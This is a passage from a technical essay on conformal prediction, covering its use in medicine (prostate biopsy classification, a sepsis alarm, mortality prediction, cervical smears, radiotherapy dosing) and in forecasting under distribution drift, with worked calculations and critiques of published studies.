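Conformal risk control, Learn then Test and conformal selection all require someone to score the loss on every calibration case. For polyps, that means comparing the marked region with a correct outline, and for compounds it means running a laboratory test. For generated text, it can mean comparing a model's radiology report with an expert's, as in Conformal Alignment. It is less obvious who could score whether an AI system acts as its developers intend.

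The scores can be wrong. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) points out that in drug discovery the recorded answers are often laboratory measurements, or labels of "active" and "inactive" that depend on a cut-off. The standard guarantees apply to the loss calculated from these recorded answers. If the experts' outlines leave out the edge of every tumour, the marked regions can leave it out too without raising the calibration loss.

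## Conformal prediction in medicine

Medicine has large archives of cases with known answers, such as biopsies graded by pathologists and hospital records that show which patients died. Researchers can calibrate on some of these cases and check the prediction sets on others. When both groups come from the same source, coverage is usually close to its target. Coverage is much less consistent for patients from other sources, and the usefulness of the sets to clinicians is also much less consistent.

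### Fourteen errors or one

Pathologists check for prostate cancer by examining thin cores of tissue under a microscope. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) added conformal prediction to a system that classifies scanned images of these biopsies as benign or cancerous. The team again included someone who already knew the method, Ola Spjuth, who had co-written a guide to its use in drug discovery.

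The biopsies came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. The researchers trained the system on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 and tested it on 794 from other men, all from the same laboratory and scanners. They calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately, at a confidence level of 99.9%. When a prediction set contained both diagnoses, the system left the biopsy to a pathologist.

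| Result for 794 biopsies | System alone | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single diagnosis | 780 | 618 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 14 | 1 |
| Both diagnoses, left to a pathologist | 0 | 175 (22%) |

The drop from 14 errors to one overstates the gain, because a pathologist would still have to get the 175 difficult biopsies right. Olsson and colleagues assumed expert-level performance on those biopsies when they estimated the combined accuracy of the system and a pathologist. With only two possible diagnoses, conformal prediction amounts to a rule for choosing the range of model probabilities in which the system declines to answer. The researchers compared the system with and without conformal prediction, but did not test a simpler rule, such as referring the 22% of biopsies with the least certain predictions to a pathologist.

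The calibration set, with 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancerous ones, was too small for 99.9% confidence. The standard formula needs at least 999 calibration cases, or 999 for each diagnosis if the diagnoses are calibrated separately. With so few cases, the standard method would have put both diagnoses in every prediction set, and a pathologist would have had to read all 794 biopsies.

The discrepancy comes from how Olsson and colleagues calculated p-values. The standard p-value includes the new case as one of the n + 1, so with 366 cancerous calibration biopsies it can't be lower than 1/367. Olsson and colleagues describe theirs as the proportion of calibration cases with more extreme scores, which can be zero. At the 99.9% level, their system therefore rules out cancer when no cancerous calibration biopsy has a more extreme score than the new one. By the rank argument, a real cancer has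 up to a 1/367 (0.27%) chance of being ruled out this way, and the corresponding figure for benign tissue is 1/472 (0.21%). The calibration set therefore supports a confidence of about 99.7% for cancer and 99.8% for benign tissue.

The system missed one of the 354 cancers in the test, or 0.28%. This is consistent with the corrected figure, but one error is too few to rule out a true rate of 0.1%. The corrected figures still assume that the biopsies are exchangeable. The 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man are likely to resemble each other, so they contain less information than biopsies from 837 men would.

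Grading the cancers on a five-step scale of aggressiveness was much harder. The system alone gave a different grade from the reference pathologist for 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). Specialists often disagree about grades too. Olsson and colleagues tried a confidence level of 67% because an expert panel had defined consensus as agreement by two-thirds of its members. At that level, 49% of the prediction sets contained only the right grade. At 80%, only 37% did, because more sets contained several grades. Twenty-three specialists had independently graded another 87 biopsies. The 67% sets contained 65% of their individual votes and the 80% sets contained 83%, so the sets reflected the spread of expert opinion fairly well.

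### New scanners and rare tissue

Olsson and colleagues then tested the system on images from a different scanner. They trained it on images from only one scanner and scanned 449 other slides on both machines, so that only the scanner differed between the two tests. The prediction sets were valid on the familiar scanner, but on the new one the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every confidence level. The sets were also invalid on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and on 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway, both of which used other scanners.

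To detect the problem, the researchers compared predictions on the new slides with those on the calibration set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. They needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, 10 for the other Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A laboratory could therefore test a system on a few dozen of its own slides before relying on it, and would need to recalibrate if it found a change. Someone has to run the test, because the prediction sets alone don't reveal the problem, and a subtler change would take more slides to detect.

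A familiar laboratory can also produce unfamiliar tissue. On 179 biopsies with rare forms of cancer or benign tissue that looks like cancer, conformal prediction reduced the system's errors from 44 (25%) to three and left 143 biopsies (80%) to a pathologist. Three errors in 179 is still 1.7%, well above the 0.1% the confidence level was meant to allow. The other 36 biopsies each received a single diagnosis, and 8% of those diagnoses were wrong. The system did not give a correct single diagnosis for any of the benign look-alikes, so it would have saved pathologists no work on them.

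### A sepsis alarm that rejects unfamiliar patients

The prostate system adds conformal prediction to a classifier that already works without it. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, has a conformal component inside it. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early antibiotics can save a patient's life. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how COMPOSER makes an estimate every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records:

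1. A neural network condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to older measurements.
2. The conformal component compares this list with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, the p-value is the share of stored examples that fit in at least as badly as the new patient.
3. If either p-value is above 5%, another network calculates the risk of sepsis. If neither is, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.

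This procedure doesn't test candidate answers or produce a prediction set, so it has no coverage guarantee. At best, the 5% would limit how often COMPOSER rejects patients who resemble the stored examples. Even that limit is unproven, because the developers didn't draw the stored examples at random. They searched the training data for the collections that gave the best predictions, taking into account the amount of missing data and the size of the model's errors. In tests at two university hospital systems, COMPOSER rejected 14% to 28% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 6.5% to 14% of those from patients with it.

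COMPOSER's conformal component works on the model's internal representation of a patient, and the developers trained the parts of the model together, so COMPOSER is not a pure wrapper. A hospital that could see only a commercial alarm's risk scores couldn't add this component.

In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, against 0.296 for a plain neural network. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's handling of old measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the conformal component. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score.

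### Deaths before and after the alarm

Few studies in this field measure patient outcomes as well as accuracy. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares deaths before and after two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in December 2022. When the risk score was high enough, a nurse received an alert and decided whether to call a doctor. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before the change and 1,152 in the five months after it.

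After the change, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that projected earlier trends forward, adjusting for how ill the patients were, predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 lives. Of the patients with sepsis, 53.4% received the full set of recommended treatments, against a predicted 48.4%. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, which is a plausible way for the alarm to have saved lives.

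However, the observed death rate before the change was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from the model's projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. Boussina and colleagues found a significant drop at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with poor access to care. The study was not randomized and had no comparison group from the same months. It also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

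Even if the whole reduction in deaths was real, the study can't show that conformal prediction contributed to it. The hospitals introduced the risk model, the conformal step that withholds scores for unfamiliar patients, and the alerts to nurses all at once, and the new system may have made staff more attentive to sepsis in general. Isolating the effect of the conformal step would require comparing the system with an otherwise identical one that scores every patient.

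Later work has not made that comparison. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, used a language model to read the clinical notes of patients whose COMPOSER scores were near the alarm threshold. In six weeks of live use in the same two departments, 58% of the combined system's alarms were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and both detected about 71% of sepsis cases. The study didn't measure patients' outcomes. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* uses COMPOSER scores to sort patients into risk groups and is not a trial of the alarm. Clinical Trials Arena describes a clinical trial with 66 physicians in the university's emergency departments that tested a different product, which gives doctors feedback from a language model.

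The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a competing sepsis monitor, TREWS, which Medical Device Network describes as the first of its kind to be cleared. In the supporting prospective study, TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and patients were 18% less likely to die when doctors responded promptly to its alerts. A coverage guarantee cannot replace evidence about detection or survival, but it could help with monitoring after approval. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and make a planned update to the model when that share rises.

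### Good coverage from a poor predictor

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct overall coverage can mean little. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, the first day's notes on intensive-care patients with kidney failure. They asked it 30 times per patient whether the patient was at high risk of dying in hospital, and built the nonconformity scores from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Half the patients in the sample had died.

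GPT-4o was right only 53% of the time because it predicted death for nearly everyone. The prediction sets had 90.4% coverage against a target of 90%, but results differed greatly between patients who died and those who survived. No set was empty, so the last two rows of this table can be derived from the published figures.

| | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.7% | 81.1% |
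| Sets with both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Sets with only the right outcome | 45.5% | 1.2% |
| Sets with only the wrong outcome | 0.3% | 18.9% |

Nearly all single-outcome sets predicted death, and about 29% of those predictions were wrong. In the original group, only 19% of patients had died. If the percentages in the table held for that group, overall coverage would fall to about 85%, and nearly two-thirds of the sets containing only "death" would be wrong. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues recommend considering separate calibration for each outcome. That would raise coverage for survivors, but mostly by adding "survival" to more sets, because GPT-4o's predictions barely distinguish survivors from patients who died.

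### Labels that no expert chose

When experts disagree about a case, a clinician might expect the prediction set to list the diagnoses the experts considered plausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts independently labelled 438 small images as normal, low-grade abnormal, high-grade abnormal or artefact. The researchers then built prediction sets from three neural networks using three kinds of score, including APS and RAPS.

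With a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the network and the score. Across all the settings tested, however, only about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. RAPS had the highest coverage, but about a third of the labels in its average set had not been chosen by any of the four experts. The simpler softmax threshold included fewer such labels but left out more that the experts had chosen. Many sets had the right number of labels but the wrong ones. With APS on one network, 93% of the sets had the same number of labels as the experts had given, counting each different label once.

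Hagos and colleagues warn that users may take every label in a set seriously because the right one is usually among them. This is a fair warning about how sets are presented, but a coverage guarantee doesn't mean that a set will match expert opinion. A set includes an extra label when the model can't exclude it at the chosen level, even if any expert could.

### A radiation dose for every point in the body

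Before radiotherapy, planners decide how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and neural networks can now predict a suitable plan from a scan. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) wanted an interval for the dose in each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume. The calibration cases are whole patients, and voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with voxels from a new patient, so pooling all the voxels would give a very large calibration set but no valid guarantee.

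They solved this by giving each patient a single score. One version uses the largest error in any voxel, so the intervals for a new patient contain the correct dose everywhere in the body with 90% probability. They split 100 patients with head and neck cancer into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated this 25 times. Average coverage was 91%. However, the typical interval was 44 to 56 gray (the unit of radiation dose) wide, depending on the part of the body, on a scale from 0 to 80. One badly predicted voxel can give a patient a high score, and high scores widen the intervals everywhere.

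A weaker version of the guarantee requires only that, with 90% probability, at least 90% of a patient's voxels have the correct dose within their intervals. This cut the typical interval width to about 18 gray, and calibrating the tumour region separately reduced it there to 8.6 gray. Brodeur and colleagues still think the intervals may be too wide for much clinical use.

A more basic problem is that a patient may have several acceptable plans. Doctors might protect either the left or the right salivary gland, for example, and accept a high dose to the other. The intervals for both glands then run from low to high, so the prediction set also includes a plan that damages both. The guarantee concerns the dose in the reference plan, but a doctor wants to know whether a plan is acceptable. The researchers suggest that future work aim for guarantees about clinically meaningful properties of the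 whole plan.

### "Personalized" uncertainty and other misreadings

In the post on medical decisions described earlier, Hullman lists four misreadings of conformal prediction in medical papers. One is that it gives "personalized" uncertainty, and another is that every conformal method has only marginal coverage. The other two are that the nonconformity score makes the method robust to distribution shift, and that newer methods keep their coverage under distribution shift without further assumptions.

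Papers still make claims about individual patients. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, write that conformal prediction gives each person an uncertainty score in addition to the guarantee for the population. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, say that by definition it estimates uncertainty for personalized decisions. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues claim error control at the patient level, although their coverage for survivors was nine percentage points below the target. The size of a set varies between patients and can be informative, but the 90% coverage rate doesn't describe any one patient, and no method can guarantee that it does for every distribution.

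In a study of multiple sclerosis, conformal prediction came close to its target error rate overall, but one kind of error was concentrated in a few patients. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) used Swedish records to predict at each hospital visit whether a patient was still in the early, relapsing form of the disease or had moved to the progressive form. They set the confidence level at 93%, which allows 7% of the prediction sets to be wrong. Across 28,323 visits by 3,595 patients, 7.3% were wrong. But 118 patients, about 3% of the total, accounted for 57% of the cases in which the system wrongly predicted the progressive form. A patient in that group who relied on the 93% figure at every visit could be misled repeatedly.

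Some of those apparent errors may have been correct predictions. Doctors typically recognise the progressive form about three years late, and for most of the 118 patients the system's p-values for it rose steadily, as they would if the disease had progressed before the official diagnosis. For others, the system wrongly classified lasting disability from earlier relapses as progression. The confidence level also did little to identify doubtful cases, since only 0.5% of the sets contained both forms of the disease and the system gave a single answer at almost every visit.

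The nonconformity score usually rates a candidate answer, though it can be misread as a measure of how unusual the patient is. A model can be confident about an image unlike anything it has seen. Hagos and colleagues tested this by adding noise to their cervical images and by showing the networks bone marrow cells. The noise enlarged the prediction sets for only one of the three networks, and the bone marrow cells did so only for a different one. Olsson and colleagues write that an empty set typically means the case is very different from the training data, but none of their 179 unusual biopsies produced one. COMPOSER's score does measure how unfamiliar a patient is, because it compares the patient with stored examples and ignores the candidate answers.

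Some methods keep their coverage under distribution shift, but each requires some knowledge of the shift. Even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which Hullman thinks makes the fewest assumptions, requires the user to choose in advance a family of shifts to protect against. A hospital that protects against changes in its patients' ages might still lose coverage when it buys a new scanner.

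## Conformal prediction in forecasting, where the data drift

A forecaster calibrates on the past and predicts the future, so the order of the cases matters. If daily electricity demand were exchangeable, January's values would be just as likely to occur in July. Real records have trends, seasons and sudden breaks, and neighbouring days resemble each other. Split conformal prediction needs only the model's errors to be exchangeable, and a good model can remove much of the trend and seasonality from them. Changes in the size of the errors are harder to remove.

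### A threshold set in calm times

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's price of a commodity, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one dollar. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus $1.64. If volatility then doubles, the standard deviation becomes two dollars and the same interval contains the true price only 59% of the time. If volatility halves instead, coverage rises to 99.9% and the intervals are twice as wide as they need to be.

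Calibrating on a mixture of calm and turbulent days doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is about $2.61, which gives 99% coverage on calm days and 81% on turbulent ones. The average is 90%, but the misses cluster, probably when people most need the forecast.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found such failures in share prices. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with GARCH, a standard model that estimates tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility. Each day they refitted the model and recomputed the threshold from the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. Coverage over two-year windows still strayed far from the 90% target for some stocks, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose four of the 12 stocks as their main examples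 because these showed the failure clearly, so the typical stock probably fared better.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. For example, a summer may have more hot days than the calibration period, while a hot day has the same effect on electricity demand as before. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

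Suppose an electricity company calibrates on 80 mild days and 20 hot ones, and every error on a hot day is larger than every error on a mild day. Half of next month's days will be hot. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest of the 100 errors, which is the 11th smallest error among the hot days. It covers every mild day but only 11/21 of hot days, or 52%, so coverage next month will be about 76%.

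The weight w(x) of an input is its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. Here it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a mild day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hot one. For a new input x, the threshold is the smallest calibration score s for which

(total weight of calibration cases with a score of s or less) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The calibration days have a total weight of 100. A new hot day adds 2.5, so the days with errors at or below the threshold must have a weight of at least 92.25, which is 90% of 102.5. The mild days contribute 50 and each hot day 2.5, so the threshold must cover 17 hot days, which makes it the 17th smallest hot-day error. A new mild day gives the same threshold. Coverage is now 17/21, or 81%, on hot days and 100% on mild ones, for an average of 90.5%.

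The proof is a weighted version of the rank argument. If we don't know which of the n + 1 cases is new and they are exchangeable, each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the weight, so each hot day is four times as likely to be the new one as each mild day. The cases scoring above the threshold have a total probability of at most α. The term w(x) in the denominator accounts for the new case's unknown score, as the "+ 1" does in the ordinary method.

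In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, which doesn't require knowing the answers for the new inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p). The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, because any such factor cancels out of the formula.

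They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel, resampling the test cases to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because the researchers had made sure that only the inputs shifted, there were only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights had exactly the right mathematical form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input came from the shifted data, which would have made that input's weight infinite. The researchers therefore capped its probabilities at 99%. The intervals based on its weights were sometimes much longer.

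Weighting also makes a calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the effective sample size by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For the electricity company this is 10,000/156.25, so its 100 days count as 64. If the new case has more than a tenth of all the weight, no finite interval has guaranteed 90% coverage. A heatwave hotter than any calibration day would have an infinite weight.

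The ratio becomes harder to estimate as the number of input variables grows. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses this problem. Sometimes the weights are easier to compute. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants prediction intervals from another hospital's data but won't share a sensitive fact about each patient. If the two patient populations differ only in how common that fact is, the second hospital can compute the weights from a single percentage.

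A related method handles label shift, where the proportions of the answers change but the cases with each answer look the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit it to a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas. It would suit a flu season in which flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Neither method helps if the relation between cases and answers changes. Once many households have bought air conditioners, electricity demand on a hot day is different, and weighting old data by temperature cannot reveal the new level.

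### Giving recent cases more weight

Forecasters often know only that recent data are a better guide than old data. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) let the user fix the weights in advance, without estimating the shift. A typical choice is 0.99 for yesterday, 0.99² for the day before, and so on, with a weight of 1 for the new case. The threshold comes from the same weighted calculation as before.

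They prove a limit on the coverage this can lose, whatever the data:

lost coverage ≤ (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if case i and the new case swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the swap does not change the distribution.

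As before, the reasoning starts with a case drawn at random from the heap, now with probability proportional to its weight. This case has at most a probability α of lying above the threshold. If the new case were interchangeable with every earlier one, it would have the same probability of lying above. Where it isn't interchangeable with case i, swapping the two can change the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ, and this change counts in proportion to the weight of case i.

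If the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the weights decline at each step. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. With ε = 0.001 the bound is 20 points, which is too loose to be of much use. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that bound is 37 points after 100 steps and five points after 300.

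A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old cases faster but leaves less data to calibrate on. With ρ = 0.9, the weights of all past cases add up to less than 9, so every 90% interval is infinite. 90% coverage needs a total weight of at least nine, just as it needs at least nine calibration cases when all cases are weighted equally. If every past case has zero weight, no coverage is lost, but only because every interval contains every number.

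The bound also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, where all the weights are 1, and it helps explain why the method often works acceptably on data that are not exchangeable. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability 50.5% on even days and 49.5% on odd days. A long enough record would almost certainly reveal the pattern, yet ordinary conformal prediction loses at most two percentage points of coverage.

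Barber and colleagues also allow the model itself to favour recent data, which ordinary full conformal prediction does not. They tested both changes on simulated data and on electricity records from the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999. They used prices and demand in each state to predict how much electricity passed between the two. In this table the target coverage is 90%, and average interval widths are in brackets.

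| Data | Ordinary method | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two sudden breaks | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Weighting the scores recovered most of the missing coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the model as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones on all three drifting datasets, because the model kept up with the changes. Conformal prediction can repair the coverage of an out-of-date model, but it is usually better to update the model too. Drift caused the original shortfall, since coverage was almost exactly 90% when the same records were shuffled.

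Forecasters can't determine ε from the data with certainty, so how well the bound protects them depends on how well they understand the drift. Tibshirani calls the choice of weights "highly nontrivial", though simple schemes seem to work well. The loss of coverage also adds to the error rate, which matters at high confidence. With a target error of 0.1%, a loss of two percentage points could raise the error rate to 2.1%, 21 times the target.

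### Adjusting the level after every forecast

Gibbs and Candès avoid modelling the drift altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, watches its own misses and changes the level it asks for. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the level in use at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. After each answer arrives, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

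where γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from a short calculation:

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer. It can't miss, so the level rises again.
2. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty set. It must miss, so the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
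3. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ × (Tα − number of misses) when t = T.
4. Rearranging, the observed error rate minus α equals (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), again with t = T.

Since the level can't leave its range, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. It is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000 steps, which is about 40 years of daily stock forecasts.

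This makes the guarantee look weaker than it is, because most of the bound allows for too few misses. Too many misses lower the level, which starts only 0.1 above zero, so the fourth step limits the excess error to (0.1 + 0.005)/(0.005 × T), or 21/T. After 1,000 forecasts the error rate can't be above 12.1%, and after 10,000 it can't be above 10.2%.

The derivation uses no probability. It holds for any sequence of answers, even one chosen by an opponent to defeat the forecaster, provided each answer arrives before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched answers as open problems. For cases where no answers arrive, they point to a 2020 method by Cauchois and colleagues, which uses one cautious level to protect against every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data.

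The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. In the commodity example, doubled volatility cut coverage to 59%. If the calibration errors still come from the calm period, the level has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.001 to restore 90% coverage. With γ = 0.005, and ignoring random variation, the level takes about 70 forecasts to reach 0.02, and coverage is still only about 76% at that point. A step size of 0.05 would move the level ten times as fast, but three misses in a row would then take it from 0.1 to below zero and make the next interval infinite.

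When the score divided each error by the predicted volatility, adaptive coverage on the stocks over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. Coverage swung much more widely with raw errors as the score, because the typical error rose and fell with the market. The long-run proof holds for either score, but a user who cares about coverage in particular years has to choose the score well.

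### Ninety per cent coverage from useless forecasts

The trivial method from the discussion of conditional coverage, which gives every possible answer nine times in ten and none the tenth time, also reaches 90% coverage over a long run. Such forecasts are useless, but the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference doesn't rule them out. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) shows that this guarantee holds even without conformal prediction, as long as the prediction sets are nested, meaning that a set at a higher confidence level contains every set at a lower one.

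A coverage record alone could not distinguish a good forecaster from a model that returns an empty set whenever αₜ is above zero and every possible answer otherwise. This model's sets are nested. Starting from αₜ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, it misses 23 times in a row until αₜ falls below zero, and then settles into about nine successes for each miss. After 1,000 steps its error rate is about 12%, almost exactly the highest the bound allows, and it approaches 10% after that.

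The useless forecaster also shows that average coverage over time implies little about coverage on any one day, since its own coverage is either 0% or 100% at every step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Gibbs and Candès needed extra assumptions to prove more. If a hidden state governs the data and changes little from step to step, and the method has run long enough, coverage is close to the target at most steps. In that setting, the best step size grows with the square root of the typical shift.

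They continued this work in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Later researchers have tried to add a useful claim about coverage at each step while keeping the guarantee for arbitrary sequences. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shrinks γ over time, so that when the distribution is stable, the threshold settles and coverage is close to the target at every step. The risk is that once γ is very small, the method will react slowly to a late, abrupt change in the distribution.

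*Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, by Areces, Mohri and colleagues, presents another successor, which lets the threshold depend on past data. Its coverage given the past converges to the target if the right threshold is a linear function of past data. This would suit a market where large errors tend to follow large errors, as long as the relation is roughly linear.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) finds that no single algorithm can be best for both arbitrary and exchangeable sequences. A forecaster who prepares for arbitrary data has to accept wider intervals or more misses than one who can rely on exchangeable data.

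### Forecasts that change what happens

Some shifts come from the forecast itself. If a health agency predicts that hospitals will fill up, and the government closes schools in response, the hospitals may stay half empty. The forecast then counts as a miss, even if it correctly described what would have happened without the closures.

Recht raised this objection in the blog posts discussed earlier. According to Hullman, Recht argues that when people want prediction intervals to help them make decisions, the decisions often change the distribution and break exchangeability. Recht adds that if people can correct a bad action later, accurate intervals hardly matter, and point predictions followed by further action are nearly optimal.

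Hullman accepts that a doctor who acts on a prediction changes what happens next, but replies that at any moment the doctor still has a model and a decision to make. A prediction set might remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis they had overlooked. Hullman thinks its value probably depends on how well coverage holds under realistic shifts, and asks whether people are still better off with a set whose guarantee has failed than with a single answer. One reader objected that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse. Recht's argument about correction seems strongest for repeated, low-stakes choices such as daily stock orders.

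Adaptive conformal inference partly answers the technical objection. Its bound holds even if the outcomes respond to the forecasts, because the proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. But the bound applies only to what happens after people act. In the hospital example, the method would count the government's success as a forecasting error and widen the next interval. An official deciding whether to close schools needs a forecast for each option, but a coverage record includes outcomes only for the options that were taken.

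The problem is easier when an algorithm changes only which inputs appear. For example, a system that designs proteins may use its model to choose the next protein to test, which causes a feedback shift towards inputs the model rates highly. If the designer knows the probability that the system picked each protein, the designer also knows the weights and can apply the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. Barber and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fannjiang and others that uses weights in this way.

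Over several rounds, each choice depends on all the earlier results, so a single weight per case is no longer enough. Tibshirani and colleagues' general formula sums a term for every possible order of the cases, and 20 cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) develops algorithms for AI systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, and tests them on synthetic optimisation problems and on active learning, where a model chooses which cases people should label next. The title is true in a limited sense, since valid weights exist for any distribution, but the user has to know enough about the distribution to compute them.

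### Election night

The best-documented forecasting system in use is *The Washington Post*'s model for the 2020 American presidential election. Gibbs and Candès report that it used conformalized quantile regression to predict each county's vote total during the count. Counties that had finished counting served as the calibration set for those that had not.

Counties would be exchangeable if they reported in random order, but the east coast reports before the west, and large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones. Early results therefore come from different kinds of counties than later results, much as the pathologists' calibration slides came from a different scanner.

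Gibbs and Candès reran the core of the method on about 3,000 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone, then predicted Joe Biden's votes from each county's ethnic make-up, age, sex, income and education. With a fixed level, coverage over stretches of 300 counties dropped well below 90% when the count moved into a new time zone, whereas adaptive conformal inference kept it close to 90% throughout.

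The replay is easier for the adaptive method than a real election night. In the replay, the method sees each county's result before predicting the next, but a newsroom has to forecast all the outstanding counties at once. At nine in the evening in New York, for example, the method has no errors from California to learn from. Barber and colleagues tested something closer to this situation by using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary full conformal prediction with a simple linear model had 74.3% coverage, against a target of 90%. Neither test measures how well the *Post*'s own intervals did on election night.

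The stock and electricity results also come from replaying old data, so they show that the methods can work on real drift, but not that anyone has relied on the methods. Microsoft's anomaly-detection framework, mentioned earlier, may be a second deployed system that runs on data arriving over time.

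## Conformal prediction for language models

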